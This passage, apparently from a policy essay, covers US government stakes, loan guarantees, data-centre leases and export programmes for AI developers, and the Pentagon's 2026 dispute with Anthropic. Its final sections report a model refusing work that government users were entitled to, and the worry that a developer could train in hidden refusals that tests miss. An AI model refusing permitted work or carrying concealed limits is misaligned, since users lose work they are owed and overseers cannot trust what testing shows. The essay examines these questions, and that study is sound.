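The same conflict could arise with AI. Suppose the government had owned 5% of an $852 billion developer, and an order like the department's June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic had cut its value by a tenth. The order would have cost the government about $4.3 billion. That sum is small beside a federal budget of around $7 trillion, so it should not stop a careful official from acting on a serious danger. The political damage could matter more. A president who had told voters that the shares would make them rich would not welcome a decision that lowered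 their price. Trump has already taken a personal interest in the returns, and reportedly said in May 2026 that he should have asked for more of Intel.

One reply is that governments already profit from the companies they regulate, because they tax them. The US government even takes a share of Nvidia's and AMD's chip revenue from China in return for export licences. The comparison with tax holds for a stake in the whole market, but less well for shares in a few companies. The Treasury taxes every company's profits, so it has little reason to care which one wins a customer, but a government that owned shares in OpenAI would have a reason to favour OpenAI.

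A government could also move the shares to a fund whose managers have no role in regulation. If the fund kept all its AI shares, its value would depend heavily on a few developers. Alaska's fund invests in a wide range of companies, so its value doesn't depend on a handful that the state regulates. If the new fund gradually sold its AI shares and diversified as Alaska's does, citizens would keep most of the benefit and regulators would have much less at stake.

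Selling shares raises a separate problem because the government often knows about regulatory decisions before other investors do. Trump told CNBC on 23 November that he would have "loved" a stake in Nvidia but worried that it might expose the government to charges of insider trading. Publishing a fixed timetable for sales in advance would largely solve this problem.

### Favouritism and political control

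By December 2026 the second Trump administration had taken stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Tad DeHaven, a Cato analyst, told CBS News that the government is meant to be a neutral referee, but that with "a personal stake in the teams" it may help the companies it owns at their competitors' expense. The government has many opportunities to do so because it awards contracts, permits and licences to companies that compete with each other, though DeHaven did not point to a proven case of favouritism.

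Altman's plan would reduce this risk by giving the government the same percentage of every leading developer, so officials would have little financial reason to prefer OpenAI to Google. But the fund would presumably not own start-ups, or the thousands of businesses that build products on the developers' models. If one of those businesses complained that a developer was overcharging it, the government would own shares only in the developer. Equal stakes in the leading developers could therefore make the government less willing to protect other companies, and protecting them is the purpose of the duties in the Hoover proposal.

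Critics also fear that ownership lets politicians run companies. Days before the Intel deal, Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his past ties to China. Tan went to Washington to see him. Trump said afterwards that Tan had wanted to keep his job and "ended up giving us $10 billion for the American people" (Fortune, 2025).

The episode is worrying, but the government owned no Intel shares when Trump applied the pressure. It didn't need shares in November 2026 either, when Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, allegedly after heavy lobbying by the White House. A president who controls export licences and contracts can influence a company without owning it. Ownership could still make interference look more legitimate, and the government could add to the pressure by threatening to sell a large block of shares. The Intel agreement limits both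 risks by restricting the government's votes and barring it from selling for a year.

Such limits may do less to reassure foreign customers. Intel made 76% of its 2024 revenue outside the United States, and warned that government ownership could subject it to foreign subsidy laws or other restrictions. An American developer with a government shareholder might face suspicion from a European hospital or an Asian bank, even if the shares carried no votes. This would be a particular problem for the allied coalition that Zelikow and colleagues proposed, because the partner governments would rely on a company whose profits went partly to the US government.

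## Federal land, power, credit and export help

Governments can also help developers indirectly, by guaranteeing their loans, leasing them sites, speeding up their permits or promoting their products abroad. American officials have sometimes attached strict conditions to this help and sometimes almost none.

### Lockheed's loan guarantee

A loan guarantee is a government's promise to repay lenders if the borrower cannot. In 1971 Lockheed, which made the Navy's submarine-launched missiles and the Air Force's largest transport plane, was close to bankruptcy. It had lost heavily on military contracts, and in February Rolls-Royce, the British company developing the engines for Lockheed's new TriStar airliner, collapsed. Lockheed's banks would not lend more without government backing. Congress agreed to guarantee up to $250 million of new loans, by 192 votes to 189 in the House and 49 to 48 in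 the Senate.

The Emergency Loan Guarantee Act allowed guarantees for any major company whose failure would seriously harm the economy or employment, and did not name Lockheed. The treasury secretary and the chairmen of the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission made up the board that decided on applications. To approve a guarantee, they had to find that the company could not borrow on reasonable terms elsewhere and would probably be able to repay.

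In return, the company had to pay a fee, pledge collateral and open its books to government auditors. It could not pay dividends while it owed guaranteed loans. The board could also demand changes in management if it blamed imprudent managers for the company's difficulties.

Lockheed borrowed as much as $245 million, repaid it all and gave up the guarantee in 1977. The government collected about $31 million in fees, but these may have been too low, because taxpayers had carried a risk that the banks refused to take.

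The conditions protected taxpayers but not Lockheed's competitors. Defence was one reason to save the company, but the guaranteed loans also saved the TriStar, a civilian airliner that competed with McDonnell Douglas's DC-10. McDonnell Douglas received no such guarantee. Opponents argued that a bankruptcy court could have kept the defence plants running without the TriStar. Zelikow and colleagues worry about this kind of misuse.

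Financial oversight also missed serious misconduct. In 1975 Lockheed admitted that it had paid at least $22 million to foreign officials and political organisations since 1970, much of it to win sales. By then the government board had been watching the company's finances for four years. Officials who check whether a company can repay its debts may learn little about how it treats customers or competitors.

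### OpenAI and the federal backstop

On 5 November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a government "backstop" could help finance the company's computing. Such a guarantee would lower the interest rate and let OpenAI borrow a larger share of the cost. Later that day she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure commitments, and that the word had "muddied the point".

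Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the next day that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, though it had discussed guarantees for building chip factories in the United States. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, replied that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He reasoned that the country had at least five frontier developers, and that if one failed, others would take its place.

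Suppose a developer borrowed $10 billion for five years, and a government guarantee cut its interest rate by two percentage points. The developer would save $200 million a year, equal to the ceiling on each of the Pentagon contracts of July 2025, or $1 billion in total. If it had a one in ten chance of default, and lenders could expect to recover half their money after a default, the government's expected loss would be $500 million. The government could charge a fee to cover that loss, and the developer would still be about $500 million better off. Officials could therefore ask for something further in return, such as fair treatment of outside customers.

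In his reply, Sacks ruled out a rescue, but not government credit in general. In July 2025 President Trump had told the commerce secretary to arrange financial support for large data centres and related projects. The White House order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), mentions loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements, in which a buyer commits in advance to buy a project's output.

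In October 2025, OpenAI also asked the White House to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres and servers. On $100 billion of eligible spending, the credit would be worth $35 billion. Congress would have to write any duty on recipients into the law itself, as with other support under a general law.

### Terms for rescuing a developer

Whether Sacks was right that other companies could replace a failed developer depends on what the government needs. Five developers are probably enough to keep coding assistants on sale. But if only one has a model with a particular skill, as Anthropic briefly did in spring 2026, its failure could interrupt defensive work for several months. A rescue would then need to last only until the government could move the work to another supplier, which might take far less than the six years Lockheed's guarantee lasted.

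An AI developer would also offer weaker collateral than Lockheed, which had factories and aircraft that a creditor could sell. A developer rents much of its computing, its models lose value within months, and its researchers can leave. The government could protect itself better by negotiating a right to run the current model if the company stopped operating. For that right to be usable, the developer would have to deposit the model's parameters and software at a secure national laboratory and train some of the laboratory's staff to run them.

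Most of the conditions on Lockheed's loan guarantee would suit an AI developer, including the fee, the audits, the ban on dividends and the power to change management. But they don't protect the developer's customers or competitors. During a rescue, the government could also require the developer to keep supplying existing customers on their current terms and not to sell its own applications below cost. Without the limit on pricing, a developer with guaranteed loans could use an underpriced coding assistant to drive out competitors that borrow at normal rates.

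Officials could try to confine the guaranteed loan to defensive work, but the money would be hard to keep separate. As with the CHIPS rule on buybacks, the loan would free up other money, which the developer could use to cut the price of its applications, so auditors would need to see the whole company's accounts.

The main objection to planning a rescue is that lenders who expect one will lend too cheaply, and the company will take bigger risks. Publishing the terms beforehand makes this worse if they are generous. If shareholders would lose most of their investment and lenders would bear part of the loss, both groups would have a reason to avoid needing the rescue. Publishing such strict terms would also make it easier for an official to refuse a softer deal in a crisis.

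### What Order 14141 asked of leaseholders

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025), on 14 January 2025, six days before he left office. He told the Defense and Energy Departments each to look for at least three sites that private companies could lease for frontier AI data centres, which were to reach full capacity by the end of 2027. Companies would pay market rent and all other costs, including environmental reviews, new transmission lines and the eventual removal of the buildings. They would mainly gain speed, because agencies were to aim to issue every construction permit by the end of 2025.

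Leaseholders would have to follow government-approved security standards for their computers, supply chains, buildings and model weights (the trained parameters that a thief would need to copy a model). They would also have to report who was financing the site and the models, and keep out any investor whom the two departments considered a security risk.

Leaseholders would have to sign an evaluation agreement with the US AI Safety Institute, then the Commerce Department's testing body. The institute would study the risks of models that companies developed, ran or stored at the site. Leaseholders would also take part in regular assessments of their models' implications for national security and, where appropriate, commit to giving the government access for security work at market rates or better. This comes close to the exchange in the Hoover essay, but the order's lease terms did not specify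 what would happen if the evaluators found a model dangerous.

The clean power condition was probably the most expensive. Leaseholders had to secure enough new clean generation to match the data centre's electricity use hour by hour. Under an annual rule, a company could buy surplus solar power during the day and run on ordinary gas plants at night. To satisfy the hourly rule, it would need storage or plants that run at night, such as nuclear or geothermal. Fossil fuel plants also counted if they captured and permanently stored at least 90% of their carbon dioxide.

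Labour standards were a selection criterion. Officials would consider whether an applicant planned to pay prevailing wages, hire registered apprentices and sign a collective agreement covering the construction work. The order did not list these commitments among the required lease terms, so the agency would have had to add them to the lease to make them binding on the winner.

The departments had to consult the attorney general about how their choices would affect competition in the AI market. They were to select at least one group of small or medium-sized organisations if a qualified group applied and they judged doing so to be in the public interest. They would also consider whether an applicant already had a federal site.

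The lease term most relevant to businesses outside the big companies required data centre owners and operators to develop plans to offer spare computing power to start-ups and small firms on non-discriminatory terms. This resembles a non-discrimination duty, but it had two weaknesses. It excluded computing dedicated to training frontier models, so a company that reserved all its chips for training would have none to offer. It also covered only computing, so a start-up might rent chips at the site and still be unable to buy access to the developer's best model on fair terms.

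Like a grid permit, a lease may go to a company other than the AI developer. The owner of a data centre could sign the evaluation agreement with no control over how its tenant built the model. The evaluation term also covered models trained elsewhere if a company later ran them at the site, but a developer could have avoided it by keeping a sensitive model on private land.

### What became of the conditions

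Trump revoked Order 14141 on 23 July 2025 through Executive Order 14318, which promised financial support for data centres. The deadline for choosing winners under the old order had passed three weeks earlier, and no company is known to have signed a lease under it. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) says Biden's order would have burdened data centres with "pages of DEI and climate requirements" (DEI is diversity, equity and inclusion). That description fits the clean power condition and perhaps the labour standards, but not the rules on security, model evaluation or spare computing, which Trump also revoked.

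| Condition in Order 14141 | Position under Order 14318 |
|---|---|
| Security standards and checks on investors | No common standard, though leases on military land are subject to security considerations |
| Agreement with the AI Safety Institute to evaluate models | No equivalent |
| New clean power matched hour by hour | No equivalent, and support extends to gas and coal equipment as well as nuclear and geothermal |
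| Labour standards as a selection criterion | No equivalent |
| Consultation on competition and a place for smaller organisations | Military land is leased competitively, but nothing is reserved for smaller organisations |
| Plans to offer spare computing to start-ups | No equivalent |

An agency can still put any of these conditions into a lease, because the revocation removed the instruction to include them but left the agency its ordinary powers as a landlord. The day after Trump's order, the Energy Department named four of its sites for AI data centres, including Oak Ridge and the Idaho National Laboratory. But without a common set of terms, each agency bargains separately, and a company can choose the site with the fewest conditions.

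Order 14318 also makes support easier for large companies to get. A project qualifies if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, if it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, if it protects national security, or if officials designate it. A small company could qualify only through national security or designation, or by joining a much larger project.

Another part of the White House order may discourage officials from attaching conditions. Federal financial help does not trigger a major environmental review if the agency lacks substantial control over how a project uses the money. The order presumes the agency lacks that control when the help covers less than half the project's cost. A $10 billion data centre could therefore receive $4.9 billion and still benefit from the presumption. An agency that closely supervised the spending might weaken its case for skipping the review, but a condition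 on how the company treats its customers would probably not count as control over the money.

It is hard to know whether companies would have accepted Biden's terms, because they could build on private land instead. Federal sites were most valuable where transmission lines were already nearby. A developer facing years of waiting for a grid connection might well have accepted model evaluations, which would have been a small burden compared with the delay, but the hourly clean power rule could have led it to build elsewhere. A government that mainly wants security and fair access would do better to insist on terms that serve those aims and leave out expensive ones that serve others.

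### The electricity pledge

Data centres can raise other customers' electricity bills even if they pay for all the power they use. Suppose a utility spends $500 million on a power line for a new data centre and plans to recover the cost evenly over 30 years. If the data centre closes after five years, about $417 million is still unpaid, ignoring interest. The utility will try to recover the rest from households and other businesses unless the data centre's owner has promised to cover it.

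In March 2026 seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They promised to build, bring or buy new electricity supplies for their data centres and to pay for the necessary grid improvements. They also agreed to seek separate rates with utilities so that households would not bear the cost.

No one can enforce the pledge directly, because it is not a contract and sets no penalty. A household whose bill rises would also struggle to prove that a particular data centre was responsible. The Federal Trade Commission could treat a breach as deception only if the promise was specific enough to mislead people.

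State utility commissions have more power because they approve the rates that customers pay. In July 2025 Ohio's commission approved terms that require large new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the electricity they say they will need, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Under such terms, the owner in the example could owe payments for up to seven years after closing. Companies that have publicly promised to cover their own costs will find it harder to argue against similar rules in other states.

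Order 14141 had given federal leaseholders an enforceable duty to cover the same kinds of cost, but Trump revoked it a little over seven months before the companies signed the pledge. The pledge also covers data centres on private land, where most of them stand, which the leases could not have done. To make its promises enforceable, the states would have to write them into rates and contracts, because the federal government generally does not set retail electricity prices.

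### Export packages

On the day he revoked Order 14141, Trump signed Executive Order 14320 to promote American AI abroad. The Commerce Department was to select packages from consortia of companies and help sell them to foreign governments and businesses. Mondaq's *U.S. Launches "American AI Exports Program"* lists direct loans, loan guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance among the financial tools available.

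The department set out the rules in a notice published by the Federal Register (2026). A package must cover five layers, which the notice calls a full stack:

1. Hardware and related infrastructure, such as chips and cloud services
2. Data pipelines and labelling systems
3. AI models
4. Security
5. Applications for uses such as medicine or education

An American company must lead each consortium as its "anchor member". The department presumes a package contains enough American hardware if at least 51% of the hardware's value comes from the United States. Americans must normally own and control at least 51% of the company that owns the model. An open-weight model can also qualify if a company that meets this ownership rule adapts and supports it, but the department will not accept one developed in a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China. A company selling an application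 built on a Chinese open-weight model would have to switch models to take part.

Applicants must also describe their privacy and security measures, name their target markets and explain how the package serves the national interest. These are mostly entry requirements for the programme. The notice does not require companies to submit models for safety evaluation, publish prices or give fair treatment to businesses that build on their models. It does state that companies in a consortium remain subject to antitrust law.

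Officials can help a selected package by introducing its sellers to foreign governments, showing it at events, giving priority to its export licence applications and referring it to federal lenders. The law firm Pillsbury suggests one lender could be the Export-Import Bank, which launched a programme for AI exports in May 2026. The notice does not guarantee any of this help in a particular case. A selected consortium could still fail to get a licence or a loan, and the department may support its competitors.

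### Who are the national champions?

On 15 November 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration planned to name more than two dozen "national champions" in AI. *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI 'national champions'* (Stan, 2026) lists Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic among them. Anthropic was included even though the Pentagon had excluded it from defence work. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI* lists the benefits as faster export licences, government support abroad and access to federal finance, citing the Commerce Department's export programme website.

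The next day the department named the first 33 consortia. It had received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026), so it had selected about 42%. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* reports 19 different anchor companies on the published list, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake. Some of the 19 lead more than one consortium.

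It is not entirely clear whether this was the list of champions. The benefits match, and the announcement came when the Wall Street Journal had said it might. But 19 anchor companies are fewer than the expected two dozen or more, so the label may have been meant to include other consortium members. Three days later, Stan (2026), in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, still wrote that the champions were yet to be named. By then the department had published its selected consortia, but no separate list of national champions is known to have appeared.

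The April 2026 notice uses a similar term, "National Champion Enterprise", for a foreign company that provides the models or most of the hardware in a package for its own country. A French developer could qualify in a package for France, but not in one for Germany. OpenAI and Nvidia could not qualify because they are American. The champions in the November reports therefore appear to have an informal title, and any practical advantage they get comes from belonging to a selected package.

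The programme can help companies that build on other developers' models as well as the developers. Salesforce, which sells business software, offers foreign buyers AI agents that run on its own and other companies' models. It leads its consortium as anchor member, so it is less likely to be left out of the consortium's package.

A small software company is in a weaker position because, to join a full package, it has to persuade a consortium to include its application, and a developer with a competing application could object. On 30 November the department opened a second route for groups formed around one foreign deal. These groups need to supply only the layers the deal requires, so a small company with a foreign customer may not need a place in a full package.

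The Commerce Department could ask for more without making the programme unattractive. It could require a developer in a selected package to sell its model to outside application makers on terms comparable to those it gives its consortium partners. Foreign customers might also want notice before a developer withdraws a model, since the department's restrictions in June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. A developer could promise to help these customers move their data and software to another supplier, though not to keep serving them in defiance of a government order.

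### A price for export licences

In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from selling two chips to China, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, in return for export licences. Both chips were less powerful than the companies' best.

The legality of such a payment is in serious doubt. The Constitution forbids Congress to tax exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids officials to charge a fee for considering a licence application. The government could call the 15% a voluntary payment or a charge for a service. But in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo rather than the services exporters used. The 15% payment has the same defect because it is calculated from revenue.

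A court may never decide the point, because the companies with the clearest right to sue are those that wanted the licences. Nvidia told investors in August 2025 that officials expected the 15% but had not published a rule requiring it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20 chips in the three months to October 2025, so the government's share would have been at most $7.5 million.

The government used another method for the H200, a more powerful chip. Trump said in December 2025 that the government would take 25% of sales to China, and in January 2026 he imposed a 25% tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States. Chips made in Taiwan would incur the tariff if they passed through the United States on their way to China. A tariff on imports avoids the most obvious constitutional objection, although an importer could argue that it is really a tax on exports.

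Critics also object to the payment on security grounds. They argue that giving the government 15% of the price does not make a dangerous chip sale to China any safer, and that a company should not need to pay for permission to make a safe one. A better condition would address the risk itself, for example by requiring sellers to check who ends up using the chips.

Under revenue sharing, Nvidia and AMD had to pay for permission to sell, while members of the 33 consortia in the export programme receive help without paying for their designation. Neither arrangement requires companies to treat other American companies fairly. Revenue sharing also gives the government a financial reason to approve sales, even though its officials are supposed to judge each licence on security grounds.

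### Contributions to the Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025, is an Energy Department programme to speed up scientific research with AI. It uses the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data. Technology companies have pledged $2.4 billion in tools and computing credits. The credits let researchers use a company's computers or models free, up to a set value.

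The $2.4 billion pledged is 12 times the ceiling of one of the Pentagon's AI contracts, but the pledges probably cost the companies much less than that. A credit for $100 of computing at the usual price might cost the company $60 to provide, and an unused credit costs it nothing. Scientists who build their methods around one company's tools may also become its paying customers when the credits run out. To limit that risk, the Energy Department could require that researchers be able to move their data and software to another supplier.

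No known public rule made the contributions a condition of other support. Order 14318 does not call for contributions from companies that want federal land or credit, and neither does the Commerce Department's export notice. The pledges look more like gifts, perhaps made in the hope of goodwill.

Even so, the Energy Department benefits from the credits and also decides which companies can build data centres on its land. A company bidding for a site at Oak Ridge might believe that a contribution would help, even if no official had said so. A start-up with no credits to give could not compete in that way. If the department wants contributions from its tenants, it could state the amount when it advertises a site and let companies pay rent instead. Otherwise, it could bar the officials who choose tenants from considering gifts to the mission.

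## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over terms of use

In early 2026 the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic drop two limits on how the military could use its AI models. Anthropic refused, and the government banned it from defence work. Earlier bargains with AT&T, the rocket makers and Intel put duties on a company for the sake of rivals, taxpayers or national security. This time the government wanted to remove the company's own limits, and the two sides disagreed about who should speak for the public. Two federal courts ruled on the ban within a month of each other, under different statutes, and reached opposite results.

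### The contract and the two refusals

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail how the dispute began. American defence and intelligence agencies started using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. After 18 months of vetting, the Defense Department cleared the company to support Top Secret work. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version built for national security customers, and that July it awarded Anthropic the contract with a $200 million ceiling. According to the National Law Review, Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks.

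Anthropic's usage policy for the military was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks targets without a human decision. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, so it relied on the Pentagon and its contractors to follow the policy.

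In autumn 2025 the department wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, and asked for an any-lawful-use term, which lets the government use a model for any legal purpose, even one the developer's usage policy prohibits. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, instructed officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

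Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason for each refusal in emails to Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself. He also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If an agency lawfully bought phone locations, purchase records and social media posts from data brokers, analysts could use them to study a few hundred people, but an AI model might build a profile of every adult in the country. Under an any-lawful-use term, the agency could build those profiles unless a law forbade it.

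Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. But two incidents gave officials some reason to worry about relying on Anthropic in the meantime. Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 the company's leaders told him the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. Offering exceptions was a concession, but an officer under attack could hardly wait for a supplier's approval. Later an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, though Amodei assured the department that the company had no objection to it.

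### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would bar it from defence work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. On 26 February Amodei said publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

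At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Taken literally, this would have stopped a shipyard with military contracts from using Claude for payroll, and Amazon, which sells cloud services to the Pentagon, from hosting Anthropic's models.

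Hegseth signed formal designations under two statutes on 3 March, and Anthropic received them the next day. That same morning Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. thezvi's *Anthropic vs. DoW #6* quotes the email, in which Michael asked for just one more change, that a clause on bulk data collection say "in accordance with" instead of "only as permitted under". The first phrase arguably allows anything the law does not forbid, while the second could require a law that authorises the collection. Both sides could therefore claim to have banned mass surveillance and still disagree about what the military could do.

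Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act, so no court has decided whether he could have. A government order might have overridden Anthropic's policy without any change to the model, because the policy was only a contract term. Anthropic could have relied on the exception that lets a supplier refuse an order when the buyer rejects its regular terms of sale. If Claude itself had refused a task, the department would have needed Anthropic to retrain it, and a power to put one customer's order first does not obviously extend to making engineers redesign the product.

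### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the deal's protections as "safety theater". OpenAI set out its limits in a statement of principles in July. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the company says its defence contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and making high-stakes automated decisions.

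OpenAI appears to have obtained the two limits that Anthropic was punished for keeping, and a third as well. The department may have accepted them because the contract forbids only what the law already forbids, which would fit Hegseth's January instruction. Or it may have objected to how Anthropic defended its limits rather than to the limits themselves. OpenAI's summary is not enough to tell, because the effect of a ban on "mass domestic surveillance" depends on how the contract defines the term and who decides whether a programme qualifies. If OpenAI's limits are as firm as Anthropic's were, it is hard to see why the department treated only Anthropic as a dangerous supplier.

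The department needed longer than planned to replace Claude. On 5 March, its chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by 1 September. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported on 11 September that the move was still under way.

### Why the case went to two courts

Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because federal law sends challenges under the two statutes to different courts. Section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code covers only military procurement, and challenges to its use start in an ordinary trial court. Anthropic challenged the designation under that section before Judge Rita Lin in California, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's wider ban. Section 4713 of title 41, which comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain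 Security Act of 2018, covers purchasing across the government. Challenges to its use go straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

| Measure | Whom it affected | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order to stop using Anthropic's products | All federal agencies | Lin found it unconstitutional |
| Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings | Every company that does business with the military | Lin found it unconstitutional and beyond his legal powers |
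| Designation under section 3252 | Anthropic as a supplier to national security systems | Lin set it aside |
| Designation under section 4713 | The Defense Department's systems and its contractors' work for it | The D.C. Circuit upheld it |

The government therefore lost on its widest measures but won on a narrower one, the section 4713 ban. That ban is still a serious restriction, because it keeps Claude out of the Pentagon and any work contractors do for it. But under Lin's ruling, civilian agencies can still use Claude, and defence contractors can buy it for unrelated business.

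### "Adversary" and "manipulate"

Both statutes define a supply-chain risk as the danger that somebody will tamper with a product, but they describe that person and the tampering differently.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
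| Must the supplier mean harm? | Yes, according to both courts | No, according to the D.C. Circuit's majority |

Congress wrote section 3252 after senators worried in 2010 that global supply chains exposed military computers to attack. The department's 2012 instructions described the threat as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Lin held that an American company openly insisting on its contract terms is not an adversary in this sense.

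In the D.C. Circuit, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao. He reasoned that by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, Anthropic manipulates the product's design and operation in the plain meaning of "manipulate", whether or not its motive is good. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the majority took the word to mean "arrange, operate, or control".

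A developer might train a model to refuse to choose human targets, announce the refusal, and believe it will save lives. Under section 3252, the department would have to show that the developer is hostile, which it could not do. Under section 4713, as Katsas reads it, the department need only show that the developer shaped the model so that it might not do what the military asks. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Lin could reasonably find that Anthropic had no bad motive, so the rulings do not contradict each other on what the two statutes mean.

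Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, relying on a standard rule of interpretation that a general phrase at the end of a list covers only things like those listed before it. The phrase "or otherwise manipulate" comes after sabotage and malicious functions, so she thought it should mean deceptive or subversive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat", as quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

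Henderson's reading better explains why the statute includes the word "maliciously". If any change to how a product works counts as manipulation, Congress hardly needed to mention malicious changes separately. The majority can point out that Congress chose "any person" and "manipulate" in 2018, when it could have copied the narrower words of section 3252. Both arguments are respectable, but the majority's reading has some odd results. The National Law Review suggests that it could cover a software company that is able to cut off a customer who doesn't pay, or one that sends out updates. The department would still have to find that exclusion was necessary and that no milder measure would be enough, though the court did not examine that finding very strictly in Anthropic's case.

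### Did the Pentagon punish speech?

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing people or companies for what they say about public matters. The two courts disagree directly on this question.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Hegseth acted to make an example of Anthropic for publicly criticising the government. In his announcement, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". The only analysis behind the section 3252 designation was a four-page memo by Michael, dated 2 March, which was after Trump and Hegseth had announced their bans. Michael argued in the memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Judge Lin also thought it telling that Michael kept negotiating with a company he had just called an unacceptable threat.

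The D.C. Circuit found that the department excluded Anthropic because the company refused an essential contract term. The department had worked with Anthropic through the company's years of public advocacy for AI regulation, and kept trying to do business with it after Amodei published articles calling for limits.

The order of events gives the majority some support. Hegseth threatened the designation two days before Amodei's public refusal, and offered to spare Anthropic if it signed. Lin inferred from the government's court filings that signing would not have helped, because the department would still have feared hidden changes to the model. That seems a stretch given Hegseth's offer. But Amodei had already argued for limits on military AI in a January essay and a *New York Times* interview on 12 February, so the threat followed public criticism.

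Lin is most convincing on the scope of the ban. A refused contract term explains why the Pentagon would stop using Claude, but not why a shipyard should stop using it for payroll. Both motives probably played a part. The courts still conflict, however, because Hegseth issued both designations at the same time over the same dispute, and the courts gave different explanations for his decision.

### Could Anthropic interfere with a deployed model?

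The government changed its account of the danger during the litigation. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic answered with sworn statements that it cannot access, change or switch off a model once the department has installed it. The company can alter Claude only by training a new model, which the department tests before using. The government offered no evidence against this in California.

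It argued instead that Anthropic might build hidden limits into a future model before delivery. Law&Crime's *Judges to decide if Pete Hegseth's 'retreat' should doom 'textbook retaliation' campaign* quotes Anthropic's reply that the designation was now "in search of a justification". But Katsas found the worry reasonable, because Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". A defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed. He also noted that Claude's training had more than once stopped government users from doing their work. Lin's opinion describes one such incident, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

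Testing reduces this danger but does not remove it. A model might refuse none of 10,000 military test prompts and still refuse a request in one of 50,000 real emergencies. Every developer's models carry this risk, because all developers train their models to refuse some requests, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than other AI of its kind. Anthropic differed in that it had told the department what it would not allow. A rule that treats this openness as evidence of risk gives other developers a reason to say less about their models' limits, which would leave the military knowing less about what it is buying.

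### Procedure and the search for a milder remedy

Both statutes allow exclusion only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The obvious milder measure was to end Anthropic's contract and buy from another supplier. Lin found nothing in the record showing which alternatives the department had considered, and the department admitted to procedural errors under section 3252. She also held that Anthropic was entitled to notice and a chance to reply before being excluded, partly because it could easily have corrected the department's mistake about Anthropic's access to deployed models.

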